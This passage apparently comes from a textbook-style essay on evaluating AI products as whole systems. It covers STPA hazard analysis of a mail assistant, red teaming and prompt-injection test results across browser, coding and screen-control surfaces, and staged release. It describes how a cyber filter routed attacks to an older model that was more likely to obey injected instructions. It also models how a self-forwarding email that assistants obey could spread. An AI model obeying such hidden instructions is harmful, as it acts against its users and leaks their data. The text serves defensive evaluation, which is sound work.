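| Not given when needed | She leaves an urgent, correct reply waiting | H3 |
| Given when it is unsafe | She approves a draft that quotes an outdated price | H1 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | She approves a reply before the assistant has read the customer's latest message | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | She lets the assistant answer alone during her holiday, and the permission stays on afterwards | H1, H2 |

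The last type applies only to commands that continue over time, such as a standing permission, and not to a single press of a button. Each entry has to describe the real situation, not what the person believes about it. "She approves a draft that she wrongly believes is correct" would mix the unsafe action with its cause, her mistaken belief, which belongs in the next step.

**Loss scenarios.** Why would a competent manager approve an outdated price? Leveson and Thomas direct analysts to the controller's beliefs, the feedback behind those beliefs, and the rules by which the controller decides. These lead to several connected causes:

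- she believes the draft is right because nearly all the earlier ones were;
- the screen shows the draft but not the email that the price came from, or its date;
- she hears about mistakes weeks later, or never, since a customer has little reason to complain about a low price;
- she read every draft in the first week, but as her work piled up she began to read only the long ones.

Another cause is how the product team interprets the approval rate. Users approve 98% of drafts unchanged, but the figure would be just as high if nobody read them. The team concludes from it that the drafts are good, so it adds an "Approve all" button.

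In this chain, a misleading statistic leads to a design that rewards speed, which leads to an unread draft and a loss of £4,000. The team can break the chain in several places. The screen could show each price beside its source and date, and warn the user if a later email gives a different figure. The assistant could ask for separate confirmation when a message makes a commitment, but not when it is a simple thank-you, because confirming every message would only give the user more to approve unread. The product team could also measure how long people spend on a draft before approving it.

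A 2021 outage at Google had a similar cause. An automated system was supposed to take computing capacity away from services that did not use it. It received a usage figure that was too low for one critical service and, working as designed, scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so someone could step in, but the system sent no notice of the pending cut. Like the approval button, the delay gave people the power to stop a mistake but not the information they needed to notice it. Falzone and Sloss say engineers often understand the feedback in a system less well than the commands.

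### Why the risks of the parts do not add up

A company could test the model and the approval screen separately and then combine the results:

wrong messages sent = drafts × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error and *c* is the share of those errors that users catch. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the right answer only if both numbers come from the same conditions. Suppose an early trial finds that 4% of drafts are wrong and that users catch 80% of the errors. The supplier then halves the error rate, and users gradually relax. The figures below are invented.

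| Per 1,000 drafts | Early trial | Forecast for the better model | Actual use of the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Share caught | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong messages sent | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The better model leads to more wrong messages than the old one. This happens whenever the error rate halves but the share of errors that users miss more than doubles. Real users may not relax their checking that much, but testing the model and the screen separately could not rule this out.

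Leveson and Thomas list four conditions under which engineers can safely analyse the parts of a system separately. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them, and engineers must be able to examine their interactions in pairs. These conditions hold well enough for many mechanical systems. The mail assistant doesn't meet the first three, because the model's past accuracy changes how carefully the user reads. The expected-harm formula for accidents also relies on these conditions if a company takes the error rate from one test and the chance that users act on an error from another.

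Rismani and colleagues found the same problem in a system that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy, but a baby could still die if a doctor misunderstood a false alert or trusted it too much.

Two sensible features can also cause harm together, even without a factual error. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that moves meetings and tells the other participants why. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting, as it should, but emails a colleague an explanation that reveals what the appointment is for.

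### Turning hazards into rules

Doshi and colleagues use STPA to write rules that ordinary software can enforce outside the model. For the calendar assistant, one rule forbids emails containing information private to anyone other than the recipient, unless the user allows it. Another requires an email to each participant after every change to a meeting. The software blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and asks the user about doubtful ones, so users see a question only when their answer could prevent a loss.

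The researchers tested the idea on a formal model, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. With the rules, the assistant could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a low failure rate in a sample of tests, but it applies to a simplified model of one assistant, with no real users. It also depends on correct labels, because the software can block private data only if the data is marked as private.

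Rules of this kind would help the mail assistant with H2 more than with H1, because the software can check whether a client's data is going to the wrong address but can't detect from a label that £48 is out of date. Catching the wrong price still requires better feedback and a user who reads it.

### How much evidence is there for STPA?

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: the sepsis warning, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. They drew nine control diagrams, and for the image generators they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They concluded that the four steps work for AI with some changes, such as counting loss of privacy or creativity as a harm, as well as injury. They also found that a model's abilities or uses can change faster than the safeguards around it, a cause of harm that traditional STPA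 does not usually consider.

The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the study did not measure how many of the hazards another method would have missed. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found everything that older methods found and more. But they developed STPA, and those older methods look for failing components. None of these studies ran STPA and STRIDE on the same AI product, so the claim that STPA would catch more in a mail assistant rests on the reasoning above, not on a measured difference.

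One of the presenters of *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) has spent five years applying STPA and a related method to dozens of critical internal systems at Google. Falzone and Sloss report that the company's analyses found hundreds of scenarios before they could cause an outage. They do not say how many of those scenarios would have happened, and their detailed example concerns infrastructure, not an assistant that people talk to.

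### Is it worth the effort?

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the effort STPA requires, rather than its value, as the main limit on research aimed at building it into engineering. At Google, an analysis took weeks of an engineer's time, which Falzone and Sloss consider relatively little. That is little for a feature that will reach a billion mailboxes, but a lot for a company with seven developers. The developers whom Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed wanted templates, short training sessions and a link to the software they already use to track tasks.

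Language models might reduce the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to help engineers list unsafe actions and scenarios, the two steps that produce the most text. This adds another AI system that people may trust too much. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to its own analysis tool, and the hazards it identifies include a report being emailed with unresolved errors, which is much the same hazard as the manager's unread draft.

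The result also depends on who does the analysis. STPA's four types of unsafe action may be complete, but the analyst still has to choose the losses, and one who leaves out harm to the customer will not find it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that several people with different backgrounds compare their results. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure to help beginners who get stuck and to show where scenarios are missing. The written chain from each loss to its causes also lets an outsider see what the analyst left out. Snap's early data protection assessments gave one-word ratings without reasons, so a reader had much less to challenge.

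STPA gives no probabilities, which may bother a manager who has to choose between 40 possible fixes. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people do not fail at random the way worn metal does, so a probability would be falsely precise. They analyse the worst case instead. Microsoft also objects to ranking risks by multiplying likelihood and impact, because a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day in a very large product. It recommends using impact to set priorities and likelihood to choose the response.

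Microsoft's example is an argument against using the likelihood for a single use. Multiplying by the number of uses, as the expected-harm formula does, accounts for the thousands of failures. Probabilities also help the team choose between two fixes for the same accident. A better objection to probabilities is that nobody knows them before launch, particularly those that depend on how users will behave after six months. The team can at least use STPA to identify which numbers matter. For the mail assistant, it needs to measure the share of errors that experienced users catch, which it might never have considered if it had tested only the drafts.

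### When to reopen the analysis

An analysis of a mail assistant can become outdated within hours if the supplier replaces the model. The team can update the analysis without starting again, because the links between losses, actions and causes show which parts a change affects.

| Change | What to look at again |
|---|---|
| A new model, even a more accurate one | Types of error, and how carefully users read |
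| A new source of text, such as shared files | Data flows, trust boundaries and privacy |
| A new action, or the removal of an approval step | The control structure and unsafe actions |
| A new way for data to leave, such as images in replies | Information disclosure |
| New users, or a feature that is now on by default | Losses, and what users believe about the assistant |
| More approvals, or less time spent on each draft | The causes of unread approvals |

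Only the first of these is a change to the model. The last involves no change to the design, so a review triggered by new software releases would miss it. The product team has to watch for it in the usage statistics and decide before launch how large a drop in reading time would lead to a new analysis. The mail company also needs its supplier to announce model updates in advance, since an unannounced improvement could change users' habits before the company knew to check.

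## Testing the combination with attackers, users and staged release

An analysis on paper can show that the owner of the mail client needs to know how many wrong drafts experienced users catch, but measuring that takes a working product. Once there is one, the company can invite people to attack it, watch others use it normally, and release it to the public in stages.

### Red teaming a model and red teaming a product

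A red team can attack a model directly through a programming interface, or it can attack the finished product, including the search index, permissions, filters and buttons around the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, favours going beyond model benchmarks and imitating real attacks on "end-to-end systems". A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tests, which makes it useful for comparing them on known harms, while a red team can look for harms that nobody has listed.

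Microsoft's team recommends starting with what the system can do and where people will use it. The team also found that attackers don't need advanced mathematics, because simple tricks aimed at the weakest part of a product often work. In one of its cases, an application that used generative AI to process videos had a weakness that no test of the model would have found. An outdated component for handling video files could have let an attacker send requests from the company's own server.

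Red teaming is better at finding problems than at showing that there are none. A failed attack proves only that the team did not find a vulnerability in the time it had. Aim Labs needed about three months to work out how Copilot could leak data, so a two-week exercise could easily have missed EchoLeak. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviewed industry practice and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company that says it red-teamed an integration should at least state which version the team attacked, with what permissions, for how long, and what changed afterwards.

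### Claude in a web browser

A browser assistant reads web pages and can click links, fill in forms and download files for the user. Anthropic points out that every page, advertisement and embedded document could carry malicious instructions. In August 2025 the company released its assistant, Claude for Chrome, as a research preview for 1,000 subscribers.

Anthropic tested 123 attacks across 29 scenarios on Claude in a mode where it acted without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time, and 11.2% of the time after Anthropic added safeguards. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea without complete protection. Anthropic did not recommend the mode. Willison's judgment seems right for an assistant that works unattended, because at that rate an attacker with nine different malicious pages could expect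 one to work.

Results have improved a great deal since then. The Decoder reports that in 2026, attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. But Anthropic says human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do, so the score depends partly on who is attacking.

### One model on several surfaces

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests of the same model on several surfaces. (Fable 5.2 followed in November.) The safeguards in the table are specific to prompt injection and include probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser, a second filter blocks dangerous actions.

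| Surface | Scenarios × attempts at each | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 40 × 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 × 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 14 × 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 110 × 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

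The coding figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do, because the security company Gray Swan trained its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, an advantage few real attackers have. The browser figures may understate what an attacker could do, because Anthropic developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them. The results therefore don't show that the browser is the safest place for the model.

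Gray Swan also has a benchmark made from attacks that people submitted in public competitions, such as the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Fable 5.1's weakest surface on that benchmark was control of a computer screen, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding. VentureBeat reported a similar order for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded, while an attacker with 200 attempts through a computer screen succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A product team shouldn't assume that the safest surface in one test will be the safest in the next.

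The table also shows why a product team needs results for each scenario. With safeguards on, the older coding attacker succeeded in only 2.05% of attempts, but it broke 18 of the 40 scenarios at least once. It would have broken about 39 if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The weakness was concentrated in certain tasks, so a company could find out what those tasks have in common and restrict them.

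### A safeguard that opened another route

Fable 5.1 has a filter that looks for requests about dangerous cyber work. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks occurred in those requests, and none in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

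The browser test had a similar result. About 16% of attempts involved an older model, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly 12% of them succeeded, compared with less than 1% of the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled from start to finish.

This risk comes from combining two parts of the same product. The filter protects against people who want to misuse the model, but it can also pass a stranger's hidden instructions to a model that is more likely to obey them. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have made the product look much safer than it was. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus 4.8, though, because the filter may have sent it the most dangerous attacks. Gray Swan's fixed benchmark did not reveal the problem, since its attacks rarely succeeded against either model and did so at about the same rate.

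Safeguards can also change which model is the better choice. Without probes, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. With probes, the rates were 15.76% and 12.80%, so Fable 5.1 did slightly better. A company that compared the models only without safeguards could end up with a product that is easier to attack.

The product's instructions to the model also affect safety. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own chat site made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface. Anthropic says its tests for misaligned behaviour in Fable 5.1 focused largely on the model rather than on specific products. A company that builds the model into a mail client therefore has to do much of that testing itself.

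### Several surfaces at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) separates attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, from attacks through search and other tools. Sol, the largest model, scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on search and tools. OpenAI used stronger attacks on search and tools, so the lower score doesn't show that search is more dangerous. The perfect score applies only to the particular set of known attacks used on connectors.

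OpenAI also tested whether Sol asks for confirmation while controlling a computer. It scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for a general set of actions. These scores don't measure whether users read the request before approving it. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol and less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

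### Three layers of evaluation

Even a complete set of attack tests leaves out ordinary users. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three layers:

- capability, which covers what the AI system produces when tested by itself;
- human interaction, which covers what happens when people use it;
- systemic impact, which covers effects on society, institutions, the economy and the environment.

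For AI Overviews, a capability test might count false answers, and a test of human interaction would measure how many people believe them. A study of systemic impact could examine whether websites that lose visitors stop publishing the information the overviews depend on. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes capability tests as an early indication of harm but insufficient by themselves.

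The scheme helps a product team decide what kind of test to run, but the team can cover all three layers and still miss a combination risk. For example, it could test people with a chatbot on an empty page and then put the same chatbot at the top of a teenager's list of friends. The human test has to include the features of the host product that might change people's behaviour.

Expert users can also run into problems with the product around a model. Teams that used Mythos 5.2 in a safety exercise reported significant operational problems, according to a passage from Anthropic's November system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic attributed the problems to particular surfaces and tools, not necessarily to the model's ability.

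### A medical trial with 1,298 people

A trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford (Bean et al., 2026) measured how much can go wrong when people interact with a language model. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name possible causes of the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. Each person was randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home.

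When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises the results as showing that these people were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at identifying conditions. Participants left out information the model needed and struggled to use its suggestions.

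People often failed to benefit from a model that could have given them the right answer, so the problem was largely the opposite of over-reliance. A company that judged the product by the model's 94.9% score would have been badly wrong about its value.

Subject training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same summary describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors did not diagnose significantly better with a language model than with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

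The models in the Oxford trial are now old. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on a test of health advice for clinicians, up from 46.2 for GPT-5. But more medical knowledge could have raised the trial models' 94.9% by at most about five percentage points. To help participants identify more conditions, a new model would have to ask better questions or give answers that are easier to use, and only another trial with people could show whether it does.

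A company that saves money by having another AI model play the patient may miss failures that occur with real people. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people. Anthropic ran into a similar limit when it tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training could run a manipulation campaign. The model scored within the range of a dangerous capability threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

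### Testing whether the brand matters

The Oxford trial shows what can happen when a person consults a chatbot, but it does not measure trust in a host product. The participants knew they were in a study, had no symptoms of their own to worry about, and consulted a model because the researchers assigned them one. The trial did not compare a chatbot with the same chatbot inside a search engine participants had used for years.

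Researchers could extend the brand test suggested for Google's search page so that it measures placement too. They would use one model with one error rate, prepare ten answers in advance, one of them wrong, and show everyone the same ten. They would randomly assign participants to four versions of the product:

| | Familiar brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chat page | Group A | Group B |
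| Feature inside a search page | Group C | Group D |

Every participant could check an answer by opening a source and would earn money for correct decisions, so checking would take time but might earn them more. The main result would be the share of participants who acted on the wrong answer. The difference between A and B, or between C and D, would be the effect of the brand. Comparing the rows would show how much placement matters. A larger brand effect on the search page than on the chat page would be good evidence of trust transfer inside a host product.

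Suppose 30% of people act on the wrong answer under the invented brand and 35% do under the familiar one. The researchers would need about 1,400 people per brand, or 2,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Li and Aral recruited more people than that for their study of AI search.

Such a result would also help a company decide what to fix. An increase from 30% to 35% raises expected harm by one-sixth, while offering the same feature to 100 times as many people raises it a hundredfold. In this example, the number of people offered the feature would matter far more than the logo. If the brand effect were larger, giving the feature a distinct name and appearance would be more important.

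A one-afternoon experiment can't reproduce ten years of experience with a product. Researchers could record how long participants had used the brand, but long-standing users may differ from new ones in other ways. Researchers would also have to tell all participants afterwards which answer was wrong, and should avoid questions where a false belief could hurt someone before the correction.

### Replaying old conversations

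A company with an existing product can also test a new feature on records of past use before exposing anyone to it. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes the last reply, and has the new model write another. Software then labels the new replies. OpenAI used this "deployment simulation" to predict that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy.

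OpenAI checked the method by simulating an older model and comparing the predictions with what that model had actually done. For disallowed content, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.2. This is a major improvement over testing with deliberately difficult questions, which can show whether one model is worse than another but not how often users will see a bad answer.

The owner of the mail client could do something similar with old emails from users who agree. The assistant would draft replies without sending them, and the company would compare each draft with the reply the user sent. If the assistant quoted £48 for a chair and the sales manager had quoted £58, the comparison would reveal the mistake. But it couldn't show whether the manager would have caught it, because she never saw the draft. Replayed conversations also can't show how users would change what they ask, or how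 attackers would respond to the launch.

### Releasing the feature in stages

In a staged release, a company gives the feature to a small share of users, monitors the results, and expands only if they stay within limits it set in advance. The company can also expand what the feature may do in stages. The mail assistant could first summarise messages, then draft replies, and only later send them. OpenAI planned this kind of release for Astra, offering its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers.

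The choice of early users affects what a company learns. Snap's paying subscribers turned out to be much younger than Snapchat's users as a whole, and volunteers for an experimental search feature may know more about AI than other people. A random selection of users gives a better estimate of what will happen after the full release.

The company also needs a comparison group of similar users who don't have the feature, because people send wrong prices without AI too. If managers send ten wrong prices per 1,000 emails with the assistant and seven without it, the assistant adds three. Without the comparison group, the company might blame the assistant for all ten or dismiss them all as human error.

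Comparing users with and without a feature doesn't work for every product. If X had given Grok's image editor to half its users, those users could still have edited pictures of the other half. Both groups would have contained victims, so comparing them would have underestimated the harm. X could have compared countries or separate communities instead, although pictures cross those boundaries too.

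### What no accidents can prove

Suppose 10,000 people each use the new feature once, and nothing serious happens. If the true chance of a serious event is *p* per use and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no events in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 10,000 uses, *p* could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would cause 300,000 serious events.

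| Uses without a serious event | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence | Events at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a company that cannot accept 300,000 serious events in a billion uses needs more evidence than a trial of this size with no serious events. It can get some of that evidence from replayed conversations, red teaming and knowledge of how the product works. For example, a rule that prevents the assistant from sending money may protect better against one kind of loss than millions of uneventful trials.

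The calculation also assumes that the company notices every serious event. If it learns of only one in ten, the upper limit is ten times as high, or 3 million events in a billion uses. Another assumption is that each use is independent. If 500 people each use the feature 20 times, and the risk depends mainly on the person, the trial is closer to 500 independent observations than to 10,000. If a chatbot is dangerous for a few very vulnerable people, a group that small might not include any of them.

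Even if Anthropic had drawn its 110 browser scenarios at random from everything attackers might try, finding no successful attacks would, by the same formula, still be compatible with a success rate of up to 2.7%. Attackers may also ignore a feature with 10,000 users but spend months on one with a billion, so a small trial without incidents is very weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

### An attack that appears only at full scale

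Some attacks can pass every early stage because they need many users to work. The self-forwarding email from the discussion of safety frameworks is one example. During a staged release, only a share *s* of the user's contacts have the assistant, so the number of new mailboxes that each affected mailbox infects becomes

R = *s* × *k* × *p*

With 50 contacts (*k*) and a 3% chance that an assistant obeys the message (*p*), as before, R is 0.015 when 1% of people have the assistant and 0.75 when half do. The attack soon dies out at both stages. It can keep growing only when more than two-thirds of people have the assistant.

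The company could therefore see no trouble at 1%, 10% and 50% of users, then fail to contain the attack after the last expansion. Real contacts tend to cluster, so an office where everyone has the assistant might reveal the problem earlier. A safer test would be to build a closed network of test mailboxes, give them all the assistant, and have a red team try to make a message spread.

### Noticing harm and stopping it

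Incident monitoring has to cover harm that nobody reports, such as a price that is too low or a data theft that the victim never notices. The mail company could check a random sample of messages from users who have agreed to this, ask users later whether a reply caused problems, and place fake confidential files in test accounts to see whether their contents leak. It should also accept reports from outsiders such as the BBC, which complained about Apple's summaries although it was not an ordinary user of them. Anthropic acknowledged in September that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, had caught several recent incidents involving its models.

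Testing should continue after release. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI found a new class of attacks on its browser agent through internal testing, then updated the agent with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards.

Each stage of the release has to last long enough for harm to appear. If customers usually notice a wrong price after three weeks, a company that expands the release every week will have reached three larger groups before the first complaint. The company should also decide beforehand which events would halt the release and who has the authority to halt it, because otherwise the decision may fall to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

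A feature is often easier to withdraw than a model. Apple could switch off news summaries without affecting the rest of the iPhone, but a provider that withdraws a model can interrupt every product that depends on it. Providers can still withdraw models, however. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the two models returned with a classifier that blocked a known way around their safeguards in over 99% of cases. A mail company should make sure its product still works if the supplier has to withdraw the model.

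Switching off a feature prevents future harm, but it can't retrieve a stolen contract or remove a humiliating picture from other people's phones. A company should test more before release when the damage would be permanent, and can rely more on monitoring when a mistake is easy to correct.

### Who bears the risk of the trial?

In a medical trial, participants normally learn about the risks and agree to them, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. A product trial may change a feature for a million people who don't know they are taking part. Asking for consent would be fairer but would make the results less representative, because people who agree to try an AI assistant are probably more interested in AI than other users and may check its work more carefully.

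A company can reduce this problem by asking for volunteers and then giving the feature to a random half of them. The comparison between the halves will be fair, but it will apply only to the kind of people who volunteer. The results therefore support an optional release better than a compulsory one, because switching the feature on for everyone by default would affect people the company has never studied.

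The company should decide separately when to release the feature to children. Leaving them out of the trial protects them while the company fixes the first problems, but the trial then provides no evidence that the feature is safe for them. The company should keep the feature from children until it has run a smaller, closely supervised test with children whose parents have agreed.

Consent from users doesn't cover everyone the product can harm. If the sales manager agrees to test the assistant, it will also read emails from customers who haven't agreed. On X, people used an image editor to alter photographs of women who had not consented. For features like these, the company should begin with actions that affect only the volunteers, such as editing photographs of themselves or drafting notes that stay in their accounts.

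The company gets much of the benefit of a successful trial, while early users and outsiders can end up paying for mistakes. During the trial, the mail company could promise to cover losses from errors in the assistant's drafts. If the manager then approved a draft with the wrong price for 400 chairs, the £4,000 loss would fall on the mail company, which also decides whether to expand the release.
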